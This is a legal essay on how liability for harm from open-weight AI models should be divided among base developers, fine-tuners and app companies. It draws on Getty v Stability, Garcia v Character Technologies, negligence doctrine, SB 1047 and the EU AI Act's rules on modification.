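Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability in London for using millions of its photographs. It dropped its main claim during the trial because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It also dropped a claim over infringing outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that produced them. That left a claim for "secondary infringement", which in English copyright law means dealing in infringing copies rather than helping someone else infringe. It covers a business that imports or distributes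 an "article" that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. An article made abroad counts if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.

On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that an "article" under a 1988 law need not be a physical object. Parliament passed the law when people stored electronic copies on disks and tapes, but she read it as covering cloud storage too. Model weights could therefore be an article.

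The model's weights, however, were not an infringing copy. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion did not store its photographs, but argued that it was enough for the training to have involved copying them. Smith disagreed, holding that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. In a 2004 case about video games, a memory chip became an infringing copy for the fraction of a second when it held a game's data. Smith distinguished the weights from the chip because training on Getty's photographs had altered the weights, but they had never contained a copy of one.

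Smith also made findings in case she was wrong on the law. Downloading the weights in Britain would count as importing them, and there may have been millions of such downloads. Stability would be responsible for distributing the later versions through Hugging Face. Using Stability's DreamStudio website does not count as importing the model, because the model runs on servers abroad. If Getty wins its appeal, the claim would expose companies that publish weights to liability, but not those that keep them on foreign servers.

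Smith held that Stability was not directly liable for the weights of the first version of Stable Diffusion on CompVis's pages, although Stability had supplied the computing power, announced the release and linked to the files. Getty had chosen not to argue that Stability and CompVis were jointly responsible. The company with the money may therefore not be the one that published the model, even when the public treats the model as that company's product.

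In December 2025, in the High Court of Justice case *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because no court had considered the point before and it could affect software well beyond AI. Pinsent Masons reported in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) that the case was about to reach the Court of Appeal. Smith's reading stands unless that court disagrees.

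Courts elsewhere may rule differently. Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, contrasts the judgment with GEMA v OpenAI, in which a Munich court found that OpenAI's use of song lyrics infringed copyright. Getty is also suing Stability in California, where a judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss most of its case, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

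### Harm that a developer foresees

The main objection to an intent rule is that it lets developers ignore harm they can foresee. A company could know that its model makes convincing nudes of real people, leave that ability in without disclosing it, and owe the victims nothing.

The documents in the Getty case include a warning of this kind. On 8 August 2022, two weeks before Stable Diffusion's public release, Apolinário Passos of Hugging Face wrote in a chat with Stability's staff that someone might take the open model "without safety safeguards" and generate "horrible things". Worried about reputation, he suggested releasing the academic model under another name so that the public would not confuse it with Stability's filtered service. The developers kept the name. Smith quoted the exchange only to decide who had published the model, and it doesn't show that anyone ignored a safety proposal.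 But under an intent rule, the exchange would count for little even in a lawsuit over one of those "horrible things", because it proves foresight but not intent.

Defenders of the rule reply that foreseeing a wrong is different from wanting it. Makers of cameras, phones and video recorders know that some customers will do harm with them. Arnold & Porter add that the rule still catches companies that go beyond neutral supply, and that courts can look at product design, marketing and internal messages for evidence of intent. A developer that kept an ability in its model because it expected customers to want it for fake nudes would be exposed to liability, while one that tolerated such misuse without seeking it would be excused.

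This reply is convincing for what happens after release, when the base developer can do little with what it learns. It is weaker for the months before, when the developer chooses the training data, tests the model and can still decide not to publish. The comparison with video recorders also fails for that period, because Sony could not have made a Betamax that recorded only what the law allowed, whereas a developer can at least try to leave pornography out of the training data. How well that works after others retrain the model is a separate question.

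Another weakness of this view is that it makes liability depend heavily on what people say. Mostaque's boast is among the artists' best evidence against Stability, and their case over the same model would have been weaker if he had said less. Lawyers will probably advise developers to write less down about misuse, which makes it less likely that anyone in the company will deal with it. A company can also help its defence considerably with a modest show of disapproval. Cox's warnings and suspensions counted in its favour even though it hardly ever closed an account for infringement.

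Sony Music raised a related objection in Cox. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law, protects online services from copyright claims if they meet certain conditions, such as acting against repeat infringers. Sony Music argued that this protection would be pointless if a service could knowingly keep supplying infringers without being liable. The majority replied that the Act only creates defences and does not itself make anyone liable. That may be the right reading of the statute, but a service that faces no liability has much less reason to meet the Act's conditions, so the reply does not answer Sotomayor's complaint that the decision leaves the protection obsolete.

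### What the rule means for the fake nude

Under an intent rule, the base developer would owe the woman nothing as long as it did not promote fake nudes in its publicity, internal messages or the files released with the model. A licence banning them would help its defence, as Cox's warnings did. Her lawyers would do better to examine what the developer published with the weights, such as a recipe for training the model on nude pictures of one person.

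The hobbyist is more exposed, because a LoRA that adds one woman's appearance to an image model is a small separate file with a narrow job, more like NVIDIA's scripts than its toolkit. He may also have committed a wrong of his own. The experts in the Getty case agreed that a network can memorise pictures if it trains too long on the same ones or on too narrow a set, and thirty photographs of one person fit that description. If the file can reproduce one of them, Smith's reason for clearing Stable Diffusion would not apply. The woman could then have a copyright claim over any photograph she took herself, though it would not compensate her for the humiliation.

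The host could carry any model on neutral terms. Whether that changes once the woman reports the file depends on whether courts follow Grecco and whether she can persuade them to extend it. In Grecco, Twitter was hosting the infringing pictures themselves, while a model-sharing site hosts a file that other people use to make such pictures.

A dedicated undressing app would still be liable, but a general image app whose staff merely know that some customers make fake nudes would not be. The woman could argue instead that the company made the picture itself, and the trade mark part of the Getty case offers some support. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures carried versions of Getty's watermark. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Smith treated these as Stability's own commercial communication and held that typing a prompt did not put the user in control of the output. The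 comparison is imperfect, though, because few users want a watermark on their picture, while this customer asked for a nude of a particular woman and got one.

If the customer, the hobbyist and the app company are all judgment-proof, the woman bears the loss herself. The base developer could have made the picture harder to produce, but it has no legal reason to spend money on preventing similar ones.

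## The view that base developers owe care over foreseeable modifications

On this view, a company should answer for publishing a model carelessly, even if it didn't want anyone to be harmed. For example, if it could foresee that people would retrain its image model to make fake nudes, and reasonable precautions would have made this harder, it should be liable to the people in the pictures.

This would be direct liability for the developer's own decision to release the model as it was, so Cox would not bar the woman's claim, which concerns her privacy and dignity. If she were complaining about copied photographs, she could not avoid Cox by calling the claim negligence, because federal copyright law generally overrides state claims about copying.

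Holding base developers to a duty of care over foreseeable modifications would not require a new statute. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay on the American debate, describes liability in tort, the law of civil wrongs, as always present unless a statute removes it.

### Duty to strangers and crimes by other people

People generally have no duty to protect strangers from criminals unless their own activity creates the danger. Florida's Supreme Court held in McCain v. Florida Power (1992) that a duty arises when someone's activity creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Florida courts also ask whether the defendant was in a position to control the risk, which an open-weight developer can do only until it publishes the weights.

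Many courts are reluctant to extend this duty to ordinary sellers. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites rulings that car dealers need not find out whether their customers have a valid driving licence. In Hamilton v. Beretta (2001), New York's highest court refused to hold gun manufacturers liable to people shot with illegally obtained guns, because the manufacturers were too remote from the criminals. A base developer would rely on rulings like these. The woman could reply that her complaint is about how the developer built the model, while Hamilton concerned how the manufacturers marketed and distributed their guns.

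She would also face the problem that other people chose to do the harm. A deliberate crime by someone else often breaks the chain of causation between a careless act and an injury, but not when the risk of that crime is what made the act careless. In Hines v. Garrett (1921), a train carried a young woman past her stop, and the conductor let her walk back through an area known to be dangerous. Two men attacked her on the way. Virginia's highest court held that the railway could be liable, because protecting her from such an attack was part of its duty.

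The same reasoning applies to an image model. If publishing it without precautions was careless because people would predictably use it to make fake nudes, the hobbyist and the customer do not break the chain of causation by doing so. But the woman must first show that the release was careless.

Another difficulty is that courts are wary of claims for distress alone. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer carelessly releases a chatbot that has sexualised conversations with a child and causes severe distress. Under existing doctrine, possibly nobody would be liable. He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release AI agents that do things which would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. An alternative version would cover models that violate the clear safety expectations of consumers or third parties. This version suits the woman better, because she is a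 third party who never agreed to anything, and an image model that draws what a customer requests is hard to describe as a wrongdoer.

### What a careful developer would have done

In 1947 Judge Learned Hand, deciding a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, gave a formula for carelessness that American courts still cite. Under it, a defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the harm.

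For a model with many derivatives, the comparison becomes B < s × N × L, where N is the number of fake nudes the developer should expect people to make with the model and its derivatives, s is the share the precaution would prevent, and L is the average harm from each. Suppose leaving explicit pictures out of the training data would cost $3 million, counting the extra work and the loss to honest users. If the developer should expect 10,000 fake nudes with an average harm of $10,000, the total harm is $100 million, so the precaution is worth taking if it would prevent more than 3% of them. If the developer should expect only 300, preventing all of them would just cover the cost.

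Juries rarely do this calculation, and nobody has reliable figures for it. But it shows that a developer cannot defend itself just by proving that determined people can get around a safeguard, because a partly effective precaution may still be worth taking. Much of the argument would be about s, which depends on whether precautions survive retraining. Fake nudes that people would have made anyway with a competitor's model don't count towards s. This gives a strong defence to a developer whose model is one of many similar ones, but a weak one to the first developer to publish a model that can make convincing nudes.

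A similar question arises in product liability, the law of defective goods, when a claimant alleges a design defect. In most US states, the claimant must identify a reasonable alternative design, meaning a safer version that the maker could feasibly have used at acceptable cost when it released the product. The woman would need an expert to describe a model that the developer could have built at the time, and that would have made her picture less likely while still being useful. She would not have to be a customer, at least in Florida, where product liability has covered foreseeable bystanders since 1976.

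The developer could have kept the model on its own servers, but it would argue that a hosted model is a different product, not a safer design for an open-weight model. Courts usually reject an alternative that amounts to not selling the product at all. A claimant has more room to argue negligence, because deciding to publish is conduct that a court can judge careless.

### Negligence and strict liability

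Some scholars would go further and make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable even if they took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil defends this for advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, due out in 2027, and would add punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. Strict liability rests on the idea that some activities are so dangerous that whoever carries them out should pay for the resulting harm. Claimants would not have to identify a precaution that the developer missed, which matters when nobody yet knows how to make a technology safe.

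Ramakrishnan, who names Weil as one of the few supporters of strict liability to have dealt with misuse, thinks the rule would cover too much. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Under a general rule of strict liability for misuse, the developer would have to pay for the theft. He also imagines a university that obtains a developer's weights and carelessly fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases. If a patient is harmed, Ramakrishnan would expect the university to be liable, and the developer only if it had reason to suspect the university would be careless.

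He argues that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model does, even though the developer receives only part of the benefit. A general-purpose model benefits many people who never pay the developer, so a developer facing strict liability might withhold useful abilities or avoid some markets. Negligence lets a court weigh those benefits. It also covers careless conduct that product liability may miss, such as failing to protect weights from theft or, in many cases, publishing them for free.

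Ramakrishnan is just as critical of the opposite extreme. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has argued that only particular applications should give rise to liability, never the underlying model. Ramakrishnan calls the idea that developers should never answer for foreseeable misuse or modification "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he leaves the limits of the duty open and accepts that courts may often need to narrow it. This is a gap in his argument, because the difficult question for an open-weight developer is how narrow the duty should be. The university example does not settle that question, because a developer can consider whether a single university is reliable but knows that some of the people who download publicly released weights are not.

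Courts may get more guidance from the American Law Institute. They have cited its Restatements, which summarize US case law, in many judgments on these questions. In October 2024 the institute approved a project to set out principles for AI liability, and Ramakrishnan is taking part.

### Suppliers of parts and makers of finished products

A base model often reaches the public inside someone else's product, so its developer can use a defence that manufacturers of parts have long relied on. The component parts doctrine limits when the supplier of a part answers for the finished product. A company that makes sound steel is not liable because a car maker designs a dangerous car with it. Under the Restatement rule that Florida courts follow, the supplier is liable in two situations:

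- **The part was defective.** The defect in the part itself must have caused the harm.
- **The supplier helped to integrate it.** The supplier must have substantially participated in fitting the part into the design of the product, and the combination must have made the product defective and caused the harm.

Ramakrishnan links the doctrine to insurance. In O'Neil v. Crane (2012), California's Supreme Court refused to hold pump and valve makers liable for a man's exposure to asbestos in materials that other companies supplied for use with the pumps and valves. The court doubted that manufacturers could insure against unknown hazards in every product that someone might use with theirs. Ramakrishnan thinks the concern may be even greater for foundation models, his term for general-purpose base models, because people can combine them with so many things.

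Substantial participation in a product's design requires more than making a part that fits. In Bearint v. Johnson Controls (2006), a federal court in Florida found that designing car seats with Saturn, the car's manufacturer, did not make the seat maker a participant in the car's design, since most parts are designed to work inside a finished product.

In the case of the app that produced the fake nude, the woman would first argue that the base model itself was defective, which would again require her to show a reasonable alternative design. The developer would answer that its model drew landscapes and portraits properly until the hobbyist changed it. If she can't prove a defect in the model, she needs evidence that the developer helped build the app. Publishing general instructions for fine-tuning probably would not count, just as making a seat to fit a car did not. Sending engineers to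 help the app company adapt the model to its service might count.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida was the first court to apply the component parts doctrine to a supplier of AI technology, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to fictional characters. She sued the company that ran the app, its two founders and Google.

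Google neither made nor distributed the app. The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google. According to Garcia's complaint, Google refused to release LaMDA in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and the two men left that November to start their own company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back.

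Judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The other claims, including product liability, negligence, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices under Florida law, went ahead against Google as well. Garcia had voluntarily dropped Google's parent company, Alphabet.

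On the component parts claim, Conway found that Google could be treated as a supplier at this stage because Garcia alleged that it had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design. Garcia also alleged that Character.AI's model came from Google. If that meant only that the start-up had used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public, then Google had not supplied a part. Conway compared this to a case in which makers of generic drugs had copied a brand-name company's labels, which did not make the brand-name company their supplier.

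Conway found that Google's provision of cloud services amounted to substantial participation. Garcia alleged that the chatbot could not have existed as a product without Google's specialised chips and that Google had worked closely with the start-up. The alleged defect was that the characters seemed human, which led a child to put too much trust in what they told him.

A claim that Google had aided and abetted the start-up's wrongs also survived. Florida law requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial assistance. Conway inferred possible knowledge from Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models. She distinguished Twitter v. Taamneh on assistance, because Twitter offered everyone the same service while Google had allegedly adapted its services to one customer. The inference about knowledge is weaker than the reasoning about assistance. *Addiction Lawsuit Against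 Character AI Can Proceed*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that the result might change at a later stage if Google produces evidence that it or the start-up had fixed the problems identified in 2021.

Google told Law360 that it had not created, designed or managed Character.AI's app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). No court tested that denial. In January 2026 the two companies agreed to settle the case, and the judge dismissed it, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). They also agreed to settle related cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The court documents did not disclose the terms (Jamaica Gleaner, *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen*, 2026).

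The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and other courts need not follow it. Its treatment of public technology may help open-weight developers, who also release their work for anyone to use. But the comparison is incomplete, because an app running a modified copy of a developer's weights contains those weights, whereas a start-up's own model built from published methods contains nothing made by the company that published them. The base developer is therefore more clearly the supplier of a part than Google was. It is less likely than Google to have participated substantially or to have aided and abetted, unless it also sold the app company hosting or technical help tailored to its product.

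Character.AI's bankruptcy shows why Google was worth suing. Investors had valued the start-up at more than $1 billion in 2023. It filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after years of lawsuits and weak revenue, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. A family that sued only Character.AI would now have to compete with the company's other creditors.

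### Anderson's test of designs and processes

Ben Anderson, then a law student at New York University, proposed in 2025 that copyright law should judge AI companies by what they could have done to prevent infringement. He criticizes the Sony rule, which almost any general-purpose model passes, and argues that the rule and vicarious liability together may reward developers for a lack of oversight.

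Anderson builds on work by the law professors Peter Menell and David Nimmer, who would replace the Sony rule with the reasonable alternative design test from product liability. They concluded that Sony would still have won under this test, because the feasible changes to its video recorder would have seriously harmed lawful users without helping copyright owners much. In an AI case, a court would consider whether the developer had a feasible alternative when it released the model, and then compare the alternative's reduction in harm with its loss of usefulness.

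Because a company can change more than its model's architecture, Anderson would also examine its processes, an approach he calls "RAD-plus". A court could consider whether the company attacked its own model to find weaknesses, filtered requests and results, and cut off repeat infringers. If the company refused to let outsiders study the model, the court could count that against it. Anderson's draft rule would make a company liable if any earlier party in the commercial chain could have adopted a safer design or process and the omission left the product unreasonably unsafe. An app company could therefore be liable because the base developer skipped a precaution, which would give it a reason to choose its base model carefully.

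Anderson admits that the test might slow development, and that industry secrecy would make it hard to establish which precautions were available at a given time. He suggests that Congress could offer some protection from vicarious liability to companies that take reasonable precautions. He thought courts were more likely than Congress to adopt his approach, but the following year Cox prevented courts from doing so for contributory copyright infringement.

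The proposal has a better chance outside copyright, since product liability already uses reasonable alternative designs and negligence already allows courts to examine a company's processes. After an open-weight developer publishes its weights, it can no longer filter requests or close accounts. The relevant evidence would therefore be how it chose its training data, what its tests found, and whether it tried limited access before publication.

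### SB 1047's rule for derivatives

Neither negligence nor Anderson's test clearly marks where a base developer's responsibility ends. California's legislature tried to set a limit in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as attacks with weapons of mass destruction that cause many deaths, or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that cause at least $500 million in damage.

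The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Its duties extended to derivatives, including unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned versions. A fine-tuner became the responsible developer only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If the fine-tuning fell below either threshold, the modified model still counted as a derivative, and the original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms from it.

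A company that spent $8 million adapting a covered model would therefore not have become its developer. The duty would have been one of reasonable care, not strict liability for everything a derivative did. The state attorney general would have enforced it, so victims would not have gained a new right to sue.

Compute and cost thresholds are easier to apply than most legal standards, and every party could have worked out its position in advance. But compute and cost are poor measures of danger. The hobbyist changes what the model is for with thirty photographs and a few hours of training, at almost no cost, while a company could spend $20 million teaching a model Finnish without making it more dangerous. The bill would have done nothing about fake nudes anyway, because it covered neither that kind of harm nor typical image models, which take far less computing power to train than the models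 it covered.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but did not make developers responsible for other people's derivatives. Computing power used to modify an existing model counts towards the threshold, so a company that does enough further training can itself become a frontier developer. The Act mainly requires safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act imposes similar duties and also does not make the original developer responsible for derivatives.

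Another California law from 2025, Assembly Bill 316, covers the chain more directly but does not divide responsibility among the parties. People sued for harm allegedly caused by an AI they developed, modified or used cannot argue in defence that the AI acted autonomously. They can still argue that someone else caused the harm, so a base developer can still blame the hobbyist.

### Uses that nobody foresaw

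Opponents of this view say that a developer cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan uses this point to argue against strict liability. The maker of a narrow model, such as one that reads X-rays, can list the likely mistakes and abuses, while the maker of a foundation model faces a vast range of them. He also notes that people may discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's dangerous abilities only after its release.

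Negligence usually requires a developer to foresee only the general kind of harm, though, not who will cause it or exactly how. Anyone who publishes an image model today can plainly foresee fake nudes. A claim should fail if no careful developer would have anticipated that kind of abuse. The objection is therefore a good reason to limit the duty but a weak reason to reject it.

A duty based on foresight can also discourage developers from looking for risks. Ignorance is not a complete defence, because a negligent developer is liable for what it should have known. But internal test results make a claim much easier to prove, as Google's research on LaMDA did for Garcia. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may respond by investigating and disclosing fewer risks, and the public depends heavily on developers to find them. He concludes that liability alone is not enough and that government bodies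 or neutral experts should check how developers investigate and reduce risks.

### Whether weights are a product

Developers also argue that product liability does not apply because weights are not a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property distributed commercially, but also includes things like electricity when they are distributed and used in a similar way. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas, words and images as products. When families blamed violent video games for killings, for example, courts rejected claims that the games' content was defective.

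Judges disagree about whether software is a product. A California state court found in 2023 that Facebook was more like a service than a product, while a federal court in the same state let claims about allegedly defective features of social media platforms continue. In Garcia, Conway treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. She also declined to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

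The woman could use the same distinction by challenging the developer's choice of training data and safeguards rather than the content of the picture. But a free download may fall outside product liability, which applies mainly to businesses that sell or distribute goods commercially. For that reason, Ramakrishnan expects product liability not to cover many open releases. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in 2025, would create a federal claim against AI developers based on product liability principles.

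Negligence avoids the question because it applies to conduct whether or not a product is involved, but the claimant must prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan would ease that burden by letting a jury infer carelessness when a model clearly malfunctions, as when a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. His proposal would not help the woman much, since the model that made the picture of her did exactly what the customer asked. She would still need evidence of what the developer knew before release and what it could have changed, and most of that evidence would be in the developer's files.

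## The view that responsibility passes to whoever modifies or deploys the model

The third view holds that whoever modifies or deploys a model is responsible for the harm that results from their changes or use. If a garage converts a delivery van into a minibus, the garage is responsible for the seats it installs, not the van's manufacturer. Similarly, the hobbyist would be responsible for the file that enabled an image model to reproduce one woman's appearance, and the app company for selling pictures made with it. The base developer would be responsible for its own training and testing, but not for a purpose that others later gave the model.

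Knowledge matters to this argument as much as control. A developer may foresee that somebody will make fake nudes, but only the hobbyist knew that this file would show this woman, and only the app company knew what its subscribers were paying for. The hobbyist and the app company could also have prevented the picture more easily. The hobbyist only had to leave her photographs alone, and the app company could have refused requests for nudes of real people. The developer could have acted only by weakening the model for everyone, including artists who draw nudes lawfully.

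The effect of this view depends on whether the modifier's responsibility replaces the developer's or adds to it. If it replaces the developer's, a developer escapes the consequences of a careless release as soon as anyone alters the weights, whereas an injured person can sue both if their responsibilities are cumulative. Two EU laws contain detailed versions of this view. The AI Act sets safety and documentation duties that regulators enforce, while the Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injured people.

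### The Commission's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Releasing it for free also counts if done as part of a commercial activity. Providers must write technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk", which covers the most capable models, must also assess and reduce large-scale dangers. The Act states that others may fine-tune a model into a new one, but does not specify when the fine-tuner becomes a provider.

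The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission takes it as an indication of such a difference if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used in the original training.

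Suppose the original training took 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which puts the line at about 3.3 × 10²³. If the hobbyist trains a small LoRA for 15 minutes on a consumer graphics chip that performs 5 × 10¹³ operations a second, he uses 4.5 × 10¹⁶ operations, about one seven-millionth of the line. Reaching the line on that chip would take about 211 years of continuous training. A company with a thousand such chips could reach it in 77 days.

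Fine-tuners often don't know how much computing power the developer used to train the original model. If they can't estimate it either, the European Commission (2025) sets a fixed threshold: a third of 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ if it doesn't. Assuming the model in the example has no systemic risk, this would lower its threshold tenfold, but the hobbyist would still be far below it.

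The Commission made the threshold relative because fine-tuning on a given set of data takes more computing power for a large model than for a small one. A fixed number would have covered minor changes to large models and missed major changes to small ones. The Commission concedes that few modifications now meet the threshold, which it calls forward-looking.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on duties only for the modification. It must document its changes and summarise the data it added, but need not do the same for the original model. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the modifier must also notify the Commission and manage those risks. The Commission justifies this by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such extensive retraining will change the risks. Negligence law similarly limits responsibility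 to what a party could foresee.

Responsibility is less clear below the threshold. In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), Orrick's lawyers infer that the original provider remains responsible for compliance even though it changed nothing, except possibly where the modifier markets the result under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the provider what it did, so a model fine-tuned on new data can have new biases and risks without anybody updating its documentation.

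The European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's *General FAQ* states that the guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act, so a judge deciding whether the hobbyist owes the woman damages need not consider how much computing power he used. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

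### What a compute test misses

The main weakness of the test, as the hobbyist's LoRA shows, is that a change can take very little computing power and still give a model a harmful purpose. SB 1047's thresholds had the same weakness. Merging takes even less computing power because it involves no training, so someone who made the fake nudes possible by combining two existing models would have used almost none that the Commission would count.

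The guidelines do not specify whether one company's repeated small modifications add up over time, and Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. The problem is harder when different people make the changes. If ten fine-tuners each used a tenth of the original computing power, together they would have used as much as the developer, yet apparently none of them would be a provider.

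A company can alter an AI system's risks without changing the model's weights. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, lists several ways this can happen, including connecting the model to new tools or data, rewriting its standing instructions, and loosening the filters on its inputs and outputs. For example, a regulator should care if an app company removes the nudity filter from a general image model, even though doing so uses no training compute.

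The Commission designed the test to decide who must write documentation, and the amount of new training is a reasonable guide for that purpose. A small business can also work out its position in an afternoon, which it could not do under a vague standard of dangerousness. The guidelines describe the threshold as indicative, so the Commission could in principle treat a significant change that uses little compute as enough. Its FAQ is less flexible, because it describes the exceptional cases as "specifically" those that use more than a third of the original compute. It would be a mistake to use the threshold to decide compensation, because that would excuse nearly everyone who makes a harmful derivative.

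### Article 25 and changes of purpose

Article 25 of the AI Act comes closer to the idea that responsibility follows purpose. It covers only AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, and these systems are finished applications, not models. They include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for listed uses in eight areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, allow for human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment, which is a check against the Act's requirements.

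activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces the rule that transfers these duties. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system becomes its provider, although a contract can allocate the duties differently. So does anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. Article 25 also covers someone who changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

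Schnurr illustrates the change of purpose with a company that licenses a general chat system and uses it to rank job applicants from their CVs. The company only writes a prompt and connects the system to its recruitment files, without altering the model, but it becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it chose to use the system for hiring. The law thus puts the duty on the only party that knew about this use.

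His harder cases involve purposes that nobody clearly chose. If a company gives its staff a general assistant and people in HR use it to summarise CVs and compare candidates, it is unclear whether the company has changed the system's purpose. A strict answer would turn many ordinary employers into providers. An agent, meaning a system that plans and acts with little supervision, might end up doing a high-risk task without any human deciding that it should, whereas Article 25 assumes that somebody made that decision.

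For systems that were already high-risk, the Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original conformity assessment did not foresee or plan, and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The original provider therefore influences where its own responsibility ends, because fewer changes will count as substantial if its assessment describes future changes broadly. General-purpose systems have no such assessment, so changes to them cannot be judged against it in the same way.

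Control can also be so dispersed that no single party has enough of it. Schnurr describes a hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One scores patients' risk before surgery, and its scores affect the advice on anaesthetic doses, the sensitivity of ward alarms and the allocation of beds. Its vendor releases a planned update that makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The update is not a substantial modification and nobody changes the alarms, but they may become less reliable because the new scores differ from those the vendors tested them with. A rule that assigns responsibility to whoever made a significant change would assign it to nobody, although the hospital could reasonably be expected to check how its systems work together.

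When somebody else takes over as provider, the original provider must still supply information, technical access and other help. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Schnurr points out that a neighbouring rule, which requires component suppliers to assist makers of high-risk systems, has no such exemption, so an original provider may have to help anyway. The Act also does not seem to require the modifier to tell the original provider about the modification.

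The original provider may still be responsible for high-risk uses that its terms of service exclude. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the Commission's 2026 draft would disregard such an exclusion if the provider's marketing or examples promote those uses.

Most of this has not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published on 24 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026).

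Article 25 does little for the woman, because making pictures is not one of the listed uses. The Omnibus deals with her situation more directly. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes a new ban on supplying or using AI systems that generate CSAM or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. The ban covers the app company's business, but it will not by itself compensate the woman.

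### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were careless. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, it covers AI and other software. The EU has therefore settled by legislation whether software can be a product, while American judges still disagree.

Under the directive, the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for its defects. If a defective component made the product defective, the component's manufacturer is liable too, provided that the product's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. Software can be a component, so a base model inside an app can be one. The component manufacturer has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product, much like the American steel company whose customer designs a dangerous car.

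Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then puts it on the market or into service, also counts as a manufacturer. If product safety rules do not define a substantial modification, it is one that changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and that creates a new hazard or increases the risk. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification did not affect. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects that existed when the product left its control, so this version of the control-based view adds the modifier's responsibility to the manufacturer's.

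The reference to foresight has the odd effect that a more careful risk assessment may leave the developer with more responsibility. If a developer predicts in its assessment that people will fine-tune its image model to make nudes, it has foreseen the change of purpose, so a hobbyist's change may not count as substantial. This is defensible, since a developer that identifies a danger and publishes the model anyway has made a choice, but it does little to encourage developers to look for dangers.

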